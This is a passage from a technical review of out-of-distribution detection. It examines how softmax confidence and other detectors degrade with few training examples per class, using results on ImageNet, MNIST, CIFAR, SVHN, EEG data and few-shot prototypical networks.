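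Accuracy predicts the AUROC only if newly misclassified inputs also get low scores, as they tend to when a classifier has too little data. The equation alone doesn't prove that errors cause poor detection. If someone randomly changed half of the test labels, measured accuracy would fall sharply, but every MSP, and therefore the AUROC, would stay the same. In the equation, A(correct) and A(wrong) would move closer together and cancel the effect of the lower accuracy.

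### Detection on correct and misclassified images

In *A noisy elephant in the room* (2024), Humblot-Renaux and colleagues studied 20 detectors on classifiers trained with some wrong labels, and asked whether detectors can tell misclassified ID images from OOD inputs. In *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger measured the two groups separately on 56 ImageNet classifiers, all ResNet-50 networks trained with different methods. The table gives AUROCs for MSP and two detectors that use internal features. KNN measures the distance to nearby training examples, and GRAM uses statistics of the activations in several layers.

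| Detector | Correct ID against OOD | Misclassified ID against OOD | Correct against misclassified ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.7% | 67.7% | 84.8% |
| KNN | 89.1% | 84.0% | 63.2% |
| GRAM | 89.7% | 89.7% | 50.0% |

The three detectors are almost equally good on correctly classified images. MSP does much worse on misclassified images because it gives them low scores, which is also why it is good at finding errors. KNN's AUROC on all ID images together was 87.9%. This fits the equation at an accuracy of about 77%, close to the standard ResNet-50's 76.2%.

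The 23-point gap for MSP gives a rough idea of how much errors alone could lower the AUROC. If A(correct) and A(wrong) stayed at these values, the AUROC would fall by 2.3 points for every ten points of lost accuracy, or by 10.4 points if accuracy fell from 95% to 50%. A larger drop would require detection to get worse within at least one of the two groups. This seems likely, because the two values, averaged over all the detectors, had a rank correlation of 0.87 across the 56 classifiers.

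LeVine and colleagues found a similar difference on CIFAR-10. They measured the FPR95 of four detectors separately for correctly classified and misclassified ID images. FPR95 was between 11% and 37% for correctly classified images and between 39% and 85% for misclassified ones, and every detector's FPR95 was at least twice as high for the misclassified images. Some of these detectors were designed to improve on MSP, so misclassified images are a problem for other methods too.

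Among Krumpl and colleagues' 56 classifiers, the AUROC averaged over 21 detectors rose with accuracy up to the level of the standard ResNet-50 (rank correlation 0.38) and then declined slightly (−0.08). The rise was steep for MSP. Most of the less accurate classifiers had undergone adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered images, and all 56 were trained on the full ImageNet training set. The results therefore support a link between low accuracy and poor detection, but they do not show what happens when n falls.

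Detection can also be poor when accuracy is high. In *ICONIC-444*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) trained classifiers on images of almonds, wheat and other foods from an industrial sorting machine. The four tasks averaged about 900 to 12,600 training images per class, and accuracy was between 93% and 96%, but MSP's average AUROC was only 81.1%. By the equation above, A(correct) averaged at most about 87%, even if A(wrong) was zero, so most of the failure must have come from correctly classified images.

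### Classification and detection in brain signals

In *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs*, Mulder, Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues (2026) tested the link between classification and detection on electrical recordings of brain activity (EEG) from people making or imagining movements. For each person, they trained a network on three of four classes, such as left hand, right hand and feet, and used the fourth as OOD data, leaving out each class in turn.

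About three quarters of the trials in the ID classes went into training. In the table, classification AUROC measures how well the network separates the three classes it learned. The last column gives the rank correlation between classification AUROC and the AUROC for OOD detection with softmax confidence.

| Dataset | Trials per class | Classification AUROC | Median OOD AUROC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
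| BNCI2014 | 144 | 83.7% | 54.7% | 0.58 |
| Schirrmeister2017 | 120 | 95.8% | 54.5% | 0.37 |
| Stieger2021 | 450 | 91.2% | 66.5% | 0.77 |

For five of the seven detectors, networks that classified better within each dataset also tended to detect OOD trials better. The exceptions were DDU, which fits Gaussian distributions to the network's features, and DUQ, which measures distances to class centres. Neither showed a significant correlation between classification and OOD detection in any dataset, and their median AUROCs were all close to 50%.

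Better classification doesn't always go with better OOD detection when datasets are compared. Schirrmeister2017 had the best classification but the worst detection with softmax confidence. Its networks probably made few errors, so low confidence on misclassified trials can't explain much of the poor detection. Detection also depended on which class was OOD. In this dataset, rest was easier to detect than left-hand movement, though not with every detector.

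Detection was best on the dataset with the most trials per class, and Mulder and colleagues suggest that the extra data may have helped. But the datasets also differ in equipment, tasks and participants, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the number of trials per class. The correlations within each dataset can't isolate it either, because the people in it contributed similar numbers of trials. If a person's signal is noisy, their trials may be harder both to classify and to separate from an OOD class.

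These experiments also give some indirect evidence that variation between seeds was probably not the main problem. On Schirrmeister2017, the middle half of the softmax AUROCs spanned 23 points, though this includes differences between people and between OOD classes. Averaging five networks with different seeds raised the median AUROC only from 54.5% to 58.0%. Monte Carlo dropout, which averages 50 predictions from one network while randomly switching off some of its neurons, raised it to 73.7%. However, all five networks were trained on the same trials, so averaging them could not remove errors caused by which trials happened to be in the training set.

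### Why AUROC can fall below 50%

Mulder and colleagues also found runs in which detection was worse than random guessing because OOD inputs usually got higher confidence than ID inputs. This can happen because softmax confidence increases with distance from the decision boundary. For example, if a linear classifier has its boundary at 0 on a line and the logit difference between its two classes is twice the distance from the boundary, an ID example at 1 has an MSP of 0.88. An OOD input at 0.2 has a lower MSP of 0.60, so it can be detected, but an OOD input at 5 has a higher MSP than the ID example, at 0.99995.

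*No True State-of-the-Art?* (Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) compares MSP from a linear classifier with a detector that uses the distance to the nearest training example. It uses two artificial two-dimensional datasets to show that either method can outperform the other. In the first, the OOD points lie far from both the ID points and the decision boundary. MSP has an AUROC of 0% and the distance detector 100%. In the second, the ID points are spread out and the OOD points lie close to the boundary. MSP reaches 100%, but the distance detector reaches only 32.5% because the OOD points are also near a few ID outliers.

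The linear classifier labels every ID test point correctly in both datasets, so a = 1 and the AUROC equals A(correct). A(correct) can therefore take any value from 0 to 100%, however accurate the classifier is. Because MSP can fail completely even when the classifier makes no errors, better accuracy does not guarantee better detection.

Hein and colleagues showed that a similar failure is almost unavoidable far from the training data for networks that use ReLU, a common function that replaces negative values with zero. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. If an input x is multiplied by a growing number t, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, the difference between the logits of classes k and j is

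$$z_k(tx) - z_j(tx) = t\,(v_k - v_j)\cdot x + (c_k - c_j)$$

where v<sub>k</sub> and c<sub>k</sub> are the slope and the constant for class k in that region. If one class has the largest value of v<sub>k</sub> · x, its lead over every other class grows in proportion to t, and its probability approaches 1. Only exact ties prevent this. For two classes with a slope difference of 0.5 along x and equal constants, the MSP is 0.73 at t = 2 and 0.99995 at t = 20.

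The theorem does not depend on n, so it applies equally to a network trained on five examples per class and to one trained on 5,000. It also describes inputs that real images may never resemble, because the maximum pixel value limits how far an image can be scaled up. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) includes a proof that adding an extra class to the network's output can prevent confidence in the original classes from becoming arbitrarily high far from the data.

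Small training sets could make an AUROC below 50% more likely even without extreme inputs. If a lack of data lowers the MSP of a typical ID image from 0.99 to 0.80, an OOD image with an MSP of 0.90 now scores higher than the ID image instead of lower. Classification errors can also push the AUROC below 50%. With an accuracy of 40%, an A(correct) of 0.70 and an A(wrong) of 0.35, the AUROC is 0.49, although correctly classified images still usually score higher than OOD images. These numbers are invented, and how often small training sets cause such a reversal has to be measured.

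### Why softmax confidence often works, and what few examples threaten

MSP often detects OOD images better than networks' high confidence far from the data would suggest. Pearce and colleagues argue that two tendencies of trained networks usually lower confidence on OOD inputs. They consider two-dimensional examples misleading because a network can extract few useful features from two numbers, and the obvious way to create an outlier is to move it farther out. In image data, by contrast, OOD inputs are usually unfamiliar pictures with ordinary pixel values.

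The first tendency Pearce and colleagues describe concerns the arrangement of the classes in the last layer. Each class has a weight vector, and its logit is highest for feature vectors that point in the same direction. In the ideal arrangement, all weight vectors have the same length and point as far apart as possible, and the examples of each class form a tight cluster around their own vector. This leaves a large region of low confidence between the clusters. Pearce and colleagues proved that the ideal arrangement minimises a version of the training loss, assuming among other things equally common classes and Gaussian clusters. The weight vectors they measured in trained networks came fairly close to this arrangement.

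To test whether the arrangement also affects detection, they fixed the last-layer weights of a small network in different positions and trained the rest on three MNIST digits, with Fashion-MNIST as OOD data. Every version had a test accuracy of about 99.5%, but only the ideal arrangement and the ordinary trainable weights gave a high AUROC. Detection had also changed a great deal on the artificial datasets while accuracy stayed almost the same.

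The second tendency is that deep networks filter out information that doesn't help separate their classes. An OOD image usually contains few of the features the network looks for, or contains them in an unusual combination. The feature vector h is then shorter or points less clearly towards any class. Under the ideal arrangement with weight vectors of length 1, Pearce and colleagues approximate the MSP as

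$$\text{MSP} \approx \frac{1}{1 + (K-1)\exp\!\left[-\lVert h \rVert \left(\frac{1}{K-1} + \cos\theta\right)\right]}$$

where ‖h‖ is the length of the feature vector and θ is its angle to the nearest class vector. For ten classes, a length of 10 and a cosine of 0.9 give an MSP of 0.9996. Halving the length reduces it to 0.946, and reducing the cosine to 0.5 as well brings it down to 0.70.

To look for this filtering directly, they trained a network on small black-and-white versions of MNIST digits and then fed it about 100 million random patterns. The patterns with the highest confidence all had features that resembled digits. They also estimated why softmax confidence fails on ordinary image datasets, using networks trained from scratch. Overconfidence in the regions beyond the training clusters, together with overlap between the ID classes, lowered AUROC by 4.2 points on average. Feature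 overlap lowered it by another 7.4 points, because when ID and OOD images have the same last-layer features, no score computed from that layer can separate them. This split depends on how well their estimate of the feature distribution fits the data, but it suggests that extreme confidence far from the data is not the main problem on standard image tests.

Having few training examples probably weakens the filtering more than it disturbs the arrangement of the weight vectors. The proof about the ideal arrangement concerns the training loss, and a network can separate five examples per class at least as easily as 5,000. Filtering, however, only helps if the learned features are typical of the class. If the network relies on an accidental detail such as the background colour, OOD images may have that detail as often as new ID images do, which would increase the feature overlap. New ID images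 may also fall outside the tight training clusters and closer to the decision boundaries. Keeping 95% of ID images then requires a lower score threshold, which shrinks the region where the detector can recognise OOD inputs.

Pearce and colleagues did not vary the number of training examples, so this extension of their account is a conjecture. It implies that having few examples should harm OOD detection less if the classifier learned its features from other data. In their tests of networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned, feature overlap barely harmed detection, and MSP's average AUROC was 99.0%. However, the OOD images in those tests came from clearly different datasets, such as satellite images for a classifier of pet breeds, so the result may not hold for near-OOD data.

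## How far detection falls in image classifiers

Three studies trained image classifiers from scratch on different numbers of examples per class, keeping the classes and network type the same. In the two that list their AUROCs, training on a tenth of the images lowered the average AUROC of MSP or softmax entropy by 3 to 33 points, depending on the ID dataset.

### MNIST with 40, 80 and 400 images per class

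The smallest training sets come from Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*. They trained LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on 500, 1,000 and 5,000 randomly chosen MNIST images, with equal numbers of each digit. They held out 20% of each set for validation, which left about 40, 80 and 400 examples per class. They compared 5,000 test digits with 5,000 images from each of four OOD datasets: Fashion-MNIST, notMNIST, handwritten Japanese characters (Kuzushiji-MNIST) and handwritten characters from 50 alphabets (Omniglot).

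The table gives the AUROC of softmax entropy, with n counting only the images used for training.

| OOD data | n = 40 | n = 80 | n = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 52.4% | 68.0% | 79.3% |
| Omniglot | 14.5% | 85.8% | 71.7% |
| Kuzushiji-MNIST | 66.2% | 73.0% | 84.0% |
| notMNIST | 54.2% | 66.2% | 82.5% |
| Average | 46.8% | 73.3% | 79.4% |
| Classification accuracy | 84.2% | 88.3% | 97.0% |

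The average AUROC appears to hold up until n falls to 80 and then drop sharply, mostly because of Omniglot. On the other three datasets, the average falls more evenly, from 81.9% to 69.1% to 57.6%. Cutting n to a fifth lowers it by 12.8 points, and then halving n lowers it by another 11.5, so each halving reduces AUROC more when n is already small.

The error rates are high even with n = 400 training examples per class. Raina and Schmah treat OOD as the positive class, so their FPR95 is the share of digits wrongly flagged as OOD when the detector catches 95% of OOD images. For softmax entropy, it averages 65.0% at n = 400, 73.7% at n = 80 and 92.7% at n = 40.

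For notMNIST, the AUROC at n = 400 is close to the 85% that Hendrycks and Gimpel reported for MSP with about 6,000 digits per class. The comparison is rough because their network was fully connected, but it suggests that most of the drop in AUROC on notMNIST occurs below a few hundred examples per class.

Misclassified digits cannot explain most of the decline. At n = 40 the accuracy was 84.2%, so even if every misclassified digit had been scored as more OOD than every OOD image, the average AUROC for correctly classified digits would have been at most 46.8/0.842 = 55.6%. At n = 400 that average was at least 78.7%, so detection fell by at least 23 points among correctly classified digits.

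The Omniglot results differ from those for the other datasets. At n = 40, the network was usually more confident about the characters than about the digits. Detection was good at n = 80 but worse again at n = 400. Choosing a different 5,000 test images on each side typically changes an AUROC by only about half a point, so the swings must come from the trained networks.

On the same task, using the largest logit as an OOD score gave an AUROC on Omniglot of 5.6% at n = 40, 28.4% at n = 80 and 59.2% at n = 400. At n = 40 and n = 80, then, Omniglot characters usually produced a larger top logit than digits did. Image brightness may be part of the cause. Omniglot normally comes as dark strokes on a white background, the reverse of MNIST, and Raina and Schmah do not mention inverting the images. If the images were not inverted, nearly every pixel was bright, which could have made the logits far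 larger than those for any digit.

Raina and Schmah report no repeated training runs. The standard deviations in their summary measure the spread across the four OOD datasets, not how much the AUROC would change with another 500 digits or another random seed. The steady decline on three datasets is better evidence than any single number in the table, although all three results at each n come from the same network.

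The amount of training also changed with n. Every network was trained for 200 passes through its training set in batches of 256, or about 400 weight updates for n = 40 and about 3,200 for n = 400. Some of the drop may therefore come from fewer updates. A Bayesian version of LeNet-5, trained for the same number of passes, reached 92.6% accuracy at n = 40, so 40 digits per class allow higher accuracy than the ordinary network's 84.2%.

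### Other scores on the same digits

A Bayesian network learns a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each weight. Raina and Schmah drew 500 sets of weights from that distribution to compute the averaged predictive entropy. Its mean AUROC was 85.8% at n = 40, higher than the ordinary network's softmax entropy achieved at n = 400.

They also tested scores that use the logits directly. The kNN score is the distance between an input's logits and those of its fifth-nearest training example. Their own variant, kNN+, adds the distance to the closest class and subtracts the average distance to the other classes. For the Bayesian network, they averaged the logits over the 500 samples before computing these scores. Mutual information, which exists only for the Bayesian network, is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual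 samples' predictions, so it is high when the samples disagree.

The table gives the AUROC of each score, averaged over the four OOD datasets.

| Network | Score | n = 40 | n = 80 | n = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Softmax entropy | 46.8% | 73.3% | 79.4% |
| Ordinary | Maximum logit | 41.4% | 50.4% | 76.1% |
| Ordinary | kNN | 86.0% | 85.4% | 92.2% |
| Ordinary | kNN+ | 84.9% | 87.0% | 94.0% |
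| Bayesian | Averaged predictive entropy | 85.8% | 91.8% | 95.6% |
| Bayesian | Mutual information | 86.7% | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| Bayesian | Maximum logit | 89.2% | 93.5% | 96.4% |
| Bayesian | kNN | 84.6% | 86.5% | 92.5% |
| Bayesian | kNN+ | 90.4% | 93.8% | 96.4% |

For the ordinary network, kNN lost about 6 points between n = 400 and n = 40, while softmax entropy lost 33. On Omniglot at n = 40, kNN had an AUROC of 99.1% and softmax entropy 14.5%. The logits of the Omniglot characters were so easy to distinguish from those of digits that the information must have been lost when the softmax and the entropy reduced ten logits to one number. With so few examples, the main problem on Omniglot was high confidence in unfamiliar regions, not an overlap between the logits of ID and OOD images.

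Pearce and colleagues had found the opposite in networks trained on at least 500 images per class, where overlap in the features did more harm than overconfidence. The two findings need not conflict, since Omniglot may be an unusually extreme test. On Kuzushiji-MNIST at n = 40, kNN scored 77.1% and softmax entropy scored 66.2%, a gap of only 11 points.

Raina and Schmah conclude that the Bayesian versions have a consistent advantage. Their averages support this for entropy, the maximum logit and kNN+, but not for plain kNN, where the ordinary network was slightly better at n = 40 and slightly worse at the other two sizes. The advantage of averaged entropy is also smaller without Omniglot, falling at n = 40 from 39 points over all four datasets to 24 over the other three.

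A higher AUROC did not always bring a lower false-positive rate. On Kuzushiji-MNIST at n = 40, averaged predictive entropy raised the AUROC from 66.2% to 75.3%, but catching 95% of the characters meant flagging 86.2% of the digits, compared with 84.1% for softmax entropy.

### A pretrained network on CIFAR-10

Raina and Schmah used only 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, which left about 400 per class for training after the validation split. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18, a convolutional network, and compared it with a Bayesian version whose prior was centred on the pretrained weights.

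| OOD data | Softmax entropy, ordinary network | Averaged predictive entropy, Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 82.7% | 83.4% |
| Places365 scenes | 92.5% | 93.4% |
| Textures | 95.9% | 96.9% |
| Average | 90.5% | 91.2% |
| Classification accuracy | 86.1% | 88.0% |

With about the same number of training images per class, softmax entropy averaged 11 points higher on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, even though classification accuracy was 11 points lower. The Bayesian network added less than a point on CIFAR-10, compared with 16 points on MNIST at n = 400. One would expect both differences if pretraining had already supplied good features, but the ID images, the network and the OOD datasets also changed, so pretraining may not be the cause. The CIFAR-10 results also cover only one value of N, so they can't be used to measure how fast detection declines for a pretrained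 network.

The ranking of the other scores also changed. The Bayesian network's maximum logit was best, with an average AUROC of 92.6%. Plain kNN, which had made up for the ordinary network's poor detection on MNIST, reached only 81.8% with that network and 81.3% with the Bayesian one. Mutual information dropped to 68.7%, which Raina and Schmah attribute to the simpler prior they used for CIFAR-10. A score that works well with few training digits may therefore do worse than softmax entropy on a pretrained network.

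### A tenth of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN

Tajwar and colleagues ran a larger comparison, with three ID datasets and 16 pairs of ID and OOD data. They trained a ResNet-34 from scratch on each full training set, then again from scratch on the first 10% of images in each class. This reduced the number of training images per class from 5,000 to 500 on CIFAR-10, from 500 to 50 on CIFAR-100, and from an average of about 7,300 to 730 on SVHN's house numbers.

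Each cell gives MSP's AUROC with all the data and then with 10% of it, averaged over three runs. STL-10 contains photographs of objects and animals, CelebA contains celebrity faces, and LSUN contains scenes. The researchers left out CIFAR-10 against STL-10 and CIFAR-100 against CelebA because the datasets in each pair overlap in content.

| OOD data | ID: CIFAR-10 | ID: CIFAR-100 | ID: SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
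| CIFAR-10 | – | 78.1 → 61.0 | 95.5 → 92.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 86.7 → 77.8 | – | 95.0 → 92.1 |
| SVHN | 95.0 → 60.5 | 80.7 → 55.8 | – |
| STL-10 | – | 79.4 → 62.0 | 95.7 → 92.5 |
| CelebA | 74.3 → 75.4 | – | 96.5 → 94.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 90.0 → 74.7 | 81.2 → 65.0 | 95.2 → 92.5 |
| LSUN | 93.2 → 81.2 | 82.7 → 66.1 | 94.8 → 92.2 |
| Average | 87.8 → 73.9 | 80.4 → 62.0 | 95.5 → 92.6 |
| Classification accuracy | 95.8 → 82.2 | 79.3 → 37.4 | 96.1 → 92.0 |

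The largest loss was 34.5 points, for a CIFAR-10 classifier detecting SVHN. When the datasets were swapped, the SVHN classifier lost 3.1 points at detecting CIFAR-10, one of the smallest losses. House numbers are easy to learn from 730 examples per class, and the smaller SVHN classifier still got 92% of its test images right. The CIFAR-10 classifier had to learn more varied classes from 500 examples each.

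Of the OOD datasets, the CIFAR-10 classifier detected SVHN best when trained on all the data but worst when trained on 10% of it. Far-OOD images that are easy to detect with a large training set may therefore not stay easy with a small one. Detection of CIFAR-100, the usual near-OOD test for CIFAR-10, started much lower but fell by only 8.9 points.

Lower accuracy accounts for only part of these losses. On ImageNet, Krumpl and colleagues found that MSP's AUROC was 23 points lower for misclassified ID images than for correctly classified ones. If the same gap applied here, the drop in accuracy would account for about 10 of the 18 points lost on CIFAR-100, 3 of the 14 on CIFAR-10 and 1 of the 3 on SVHN. These estimates are rough because the gap may well differ in these networks. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the accuracies and AUROCs support a firmer conclusion, that the AUROC for correctly classified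 images fell by at least 21 points.

CelebA is the exception to the decline, with a rise of 1.1 points for the CIFAR-10 classifier, though such a small change could be variation between runs. The share of CIFAR-10 images that MSP wrongly flagged when it caught 95% of the faces fell by more, from 78.4% to 57.2%.

This error rate also fell for CIFAR-100 images, from 68.9% to 59.3%, although the AUROC got worse. To catch 95% of the OOD images, the threshold must be above the MSP of all but the most confident 5%. With the full training set, those few images evidently had such high confidence that most CIFAR-10 images fell below the threshold. But on SVHN, the error rate rose from 13.7% to 84.0%. A user who needs to catch nearly all OOD inputs may see a different effect of small n than the AUROC suggests.

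Tajwar and colleagues trained the small-data networks for 1,000 passes and the full-data networks for 200. At a batch size of 128, the small-data CIFAR networks received roughly 40,000 weight updates and the full-data ones 78,000, a much smaller difference than in the MNIST experiment. However, the small-data networks processed each image five times as often.

Some of the large drop in detection on SVHN may come from the longer training schedule. In a separate test with a wide residual network on the full CIFAR-10 training set, accuracy kept rising as training increased from 50 to 500 passes, but the AUROC against SVHN seemed to drop after 200. The AUROC also varied more between runs than accuracy did.

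The choice of images probably mattered less. All three runs used the same images, the first 10% of each class, but Tajwar and colleagues also tried random subsets and found no significant extra variation. That finding applies to 50 or more images per class, and random subsets of five could differ much more.

The CIFAR-10 results also allow a rough comparison between training from scratch and pretraining. Tajwar and colleagues' network, trained from scratch on 500 images per class, had 82.2% accuracy and an AUROC of 77.8% on CIFAR-100 and 60.5% on SVHN. Raina and Schmah's pretrained ResNet-18, given about 400 images per class, had 86.1% accuracy and an AUROC of 82.7% on CIFAR-100 and 90.8% on SVHN. One study used MSP and the other entropy, but the 30-point gap on SVHN is far larger than the usual difference between those scores.

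### The ranking of MSP, ODIN and Mahalanobis

Tajwar and colleagues also compared MSP with ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector on the same classifiers. In the main comparison they assumed no access to OOD data for tuning, so they switched off ODIN's alteration of the input and fixed its temperature at 1,000. With these settings, ODIN is MSP computed on logits divided by 1,000. They added their own detector, POD, which computes the average squared distance between an input's features and those of 20 training images from each class, and uses the smallest of these averages.

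The table shows on how many of the 16 pairs one detector had a higher AUROC than another.

| Comparison | All training data | 10% of the data |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN better than MSP | 14 | 13 |
| Mahalanobis better than MSP | 14 | 7 |
| Mahalanobis better than ODIN | 12 | 3 |
| POD better than MSP | 13 | 13 |
| POD better than Mahalanobis | 4 | 10 |

With all the training data, Mahalanobis usually beat both MSP and ODIN. With 10% of it, ODIN usually beat Mahalanobis, and MSP beat Mahalanobis on nine of 16 pairs. A ranking from a full-data benchmark is therefore a poor guide to which detector to use with a small training set.

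The reversal is smaller than the counts suggest. On the six pairs with SVHN as ID data, MSP and Mahalanobis were within 0.2 points at 10%, and three of Mahalanobis's seven wins over MSP were ties in AUROC that the researchers settled by the error rate. Averaged over all 16 pairs, MSP fell from 88.4% to 77.2%, ODIN from 88.5% to 77.8%, Mahalanobis from 89.9% to 77.6% and POD from 89.6% to 78.4%. Each detector lost about 11 or 12 points, and at 10% the best and worst averages were only 1.2 points apart.

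Although these averages are similar, results for individual pairs differ widely. With SVHN as OOD data and 10% of the training images, Mahalanobis had an AUROC of 89.7% on the CIFAR-10 classifier and 82.3% on the CIFAR-100 classifier, while MSP had 60.5% and 55.8%. As with Omniglot on MNIST, the network's internal values still differed for the OOD images, but its confidence did not reflect the difference. But on the other four OOD datasets for CIFAR-100, Mahalanobis was close to chance, between 50.9% and 55.3%, and MSP was 6 to 15 points better.

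Tajwar and colleagues attribute the decline of Mahalanobis to the difficulty of estimating its covariance matrix from fewer images. This can't be the whole explanation, because results differed between the reduced CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 sets even though both have 5,000 images and the network has the same number of features. Mahalanobis still averaged 78.2% on CIFAR-10, four points above MSP, but averaged 59.1% on CIFAR-100, three points below MSP. The lower CIFAR-100 result may also reflect class averages computed from only 50 images each and features from a network with 37.4% accuracy.

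When the researchers used OOD images to choose the settings for ODIN and Mahalanobis, ODIN's AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN with 10% of the training data rose from 55.5% to 93.5%. This figure is optimistic because they chose the best setting separately for each OOD dataset. The best setting also changed with the amount of training data. For CIFAR-100 against SVHN, the amount of input alteration that worked best for the full-data network gave very poor results at 10%, and vice versa. A user who copied the setting from a full-data experiment could get worse results than with plain MSP.

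### Entropy across a range of examples per class

In *Towards Robust Deep Learning using Entropic Losses*, Macêdo (2022) varied the number of training examples per class on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. He trained a DenseNet and a ResNet with each of two losses, the usual softmax cross-entropy and IsoMax, which uses distances to learned class centres as logits. He used entropy as the OOD score throughout, and each point on his curves is an average over several OOD datasets.

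IsoMax gave better detection than the usual loss at almost every number of examples per class. Macêdo plots the results without tabulating them, and his text compares the two losses without saying how many points detection fell under either. Each panel's vertical scale is fitted to its curves, so a steep line in one panel can represent a smaller drop than a shallow line in another. The study is therefore good evidence of which loss detects better, but not of how far detection falls.

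His results with all the training data help put that order in context. The table gives the AUROC of entropy, averaged over the three OOD datasets he lists for each ID dataset.

| ID data | DenseNet, usual loss | DenseNet, IsoMax | ResNet, usual loss | ResNet, IsoMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.2% | 97.8% | 91.6% | 96.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 79.4% | 92.1% | 75.2% | 90.2% |
| SVHN | 97.6% | 98.9% | 88.2% | 98.0% |

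IsoMax was already 1 to 15 points ahead with complete training sets. Staying ahead with fewer examples does not by itself show that it is less affected by a lack of data, since detection could decline at the same rate with both losses.

Macêdo's full-data results can also be compared with those of Tajwar and colleagues, because both used a 34-layer ResNet and nine pairs of ID and OOD data appear in both works. MSP's AUROC was 0.2 to 9.4 points higher in Tajwar and colleagues' results on all nine pairs. With SVHN as ID data, the average gap was 6.9 points, more than twice the drop Tajwar and colleagues measured on the same pairs when they removed 90% of the training images. Differences in training can therefore change AUROC more than a tenfold difference in n, so the effect of n is visible only when the rest of the training procedure stays nearly the same.

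### Comparing the losses

Both sets of published figures include a tenfold cut in training data, so they can be compared at that point. The last column gives the loss as a share of the gap between the starting AUROC and 50%, which is chance level, because a detector that starts at 80% has less to lose than one that starts at 95%. The losses are calculated from unrounded averages.

| ID data | Images per class | Accuracy lost (points) | AUROC lost (points) | Share of the margin above 50% |
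|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | about 7,300 → 730 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 → 500 | 13.5 | 13.9 | 37% |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 → 50 | 41.9 | 18.4 | 61% |
| MNIST | 400 → 40 | 12.8 | 32.5 | 111% |

The loss grows as the starting n falls, as expected if a tenfold cut does more harm when few examples remain. But four datasets are too few to establish a general curve, and they differ in much more than n. SVHN and CIFAR-10 both have ten classes with thousands of images in each, but CIFAR-10 lost five times as many points. The MNIST figure comes from single training runs and includes the extreme Omniglot result. Without Omniglot, MNIST's loss is 24.3 points, or 76% of its margin, still the largest in the table.

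The drop in accuracy is a poor predictor of the drop in AUROC across datasets. Accuracy fell by similar amounts on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, but AUROC fell more than twice as far on MNIST. Accuracy fell three times as far on CIFAR-100 as on MNIST, but AUROC fell much less.

The number of examples per class may also matter less than the total number of images. Tajwar and colleagues' full CIFAR-100 classifier and their reduced CIFAR-10 classifier both had 500 training images per class, but the first had 50,000 images in total and the second had 5,000. On the three OOD datasets used to test both, MSP's average AUROC was 81.5% for the CIFAR-100 classifier and 72.1% for the CIFAR-10 classifier. Having a hundred classes normally makes detection harder, so the extra images from the other classes probably helped the network learn better features for all of them.

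## Detection with one to sixteen examples per class

Classifiers that work with one to sixteen examples per class are rarely trained from scratch. A network first learns general features from many other classes, and the few examples only define the new classes. How well maximum softmax probability (MSP) detects out-of-distribution inputs depends mostly on those features and much less on the number of examples.

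### Few-shot classification with class averages

*One Representation to Rule Them All* (Kvinge, Howland and colleagues, 2021) describes a few-shot task as an episode in which the classifier receives a support set of labelled examples and has to classify unlabelled queries. Researchers call a task with five classes and five examples of each "5-way 5-shot", and its support set has 25 images.

The network usually trains on thousands of practice episodes with other classes. CIFAR-FS, a few-shot version of CIFAR-100, has 64 training classes, 16 validation classes and 20 test classes, with 600 images per class. A classifier given 25 labelled examples therefore uses a network trained on 38,400 other labelled images.

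A common design, the prototypical network, averages the feature vectors of each class's support examples and assigns a query to the class with the nearest average. With one example per class, the average is simply that example. In the form given by Iwata and Kumagai (2022), in *Meta-Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Density Estimation in Latent Space*, the class probabilities are

$$p_k(x) = \frac{\exp\left(-\lVert f(x)-m_k\rVert^2/2\tau\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp\left(-\lVert f(x)-m_j\rVert^2/2\tau\right)}$$

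where f(x) is the query's feature vector, m<sub>k</sub> is the average for class k and τ is a temperature.

Suppose there are two features and three classes, A, B and C, with averages at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4). With τ = 1, three queries get these results:

| Query | Features | Squared distances to A, B, C | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| New example of class A | (1, 1) | 2, 10, 10 | 0.965 |
| Unknown class, between the averages | (2, 2) | 8, 8, 8 | 0.333 |
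| Unknown class, far from all averages | (−3, −3) | 18, 58, 58 | 0.999999996 |

MSP detects the unknown query in the middle but not the distant one, which gets a higher MSP than the real example of class A. Multiplying out the squares shows why. The difference between the logits of classes k and j is

$$z_k - z_j = \frac{1}{\tau}\left[(m_k-m_j)\cdot f(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert m_j\rVert^2-\lVert m_k\rVert^2\right)\right]$$

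The term ‖f(x)‖² cancels in the softmax, so the prototypical network is a linear classifier on its features. The network computes the distance from the query to every class, but the softmax output depends only on the differences between those distances.

Iwata and Kumagai treat the MSP as proportional to the density of the nearest class's Gaussian distribution. That would be true only if the denominator, the sum over the classes, were the same for every query. In the example, the numerator for class A is 0.37 for the real example and 0.0001 for the distant query, so density alone would rank them correctly, but dividing by the sum reverses the order.

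Some prototypical networks use unsquared distances. Two logits then can't differ by more than the distance between the two class averages, which makes the probabilities less extreme. The distant query still gets a higher MSP (0.94) than the example of class A (0.74), when it should get a lower one.

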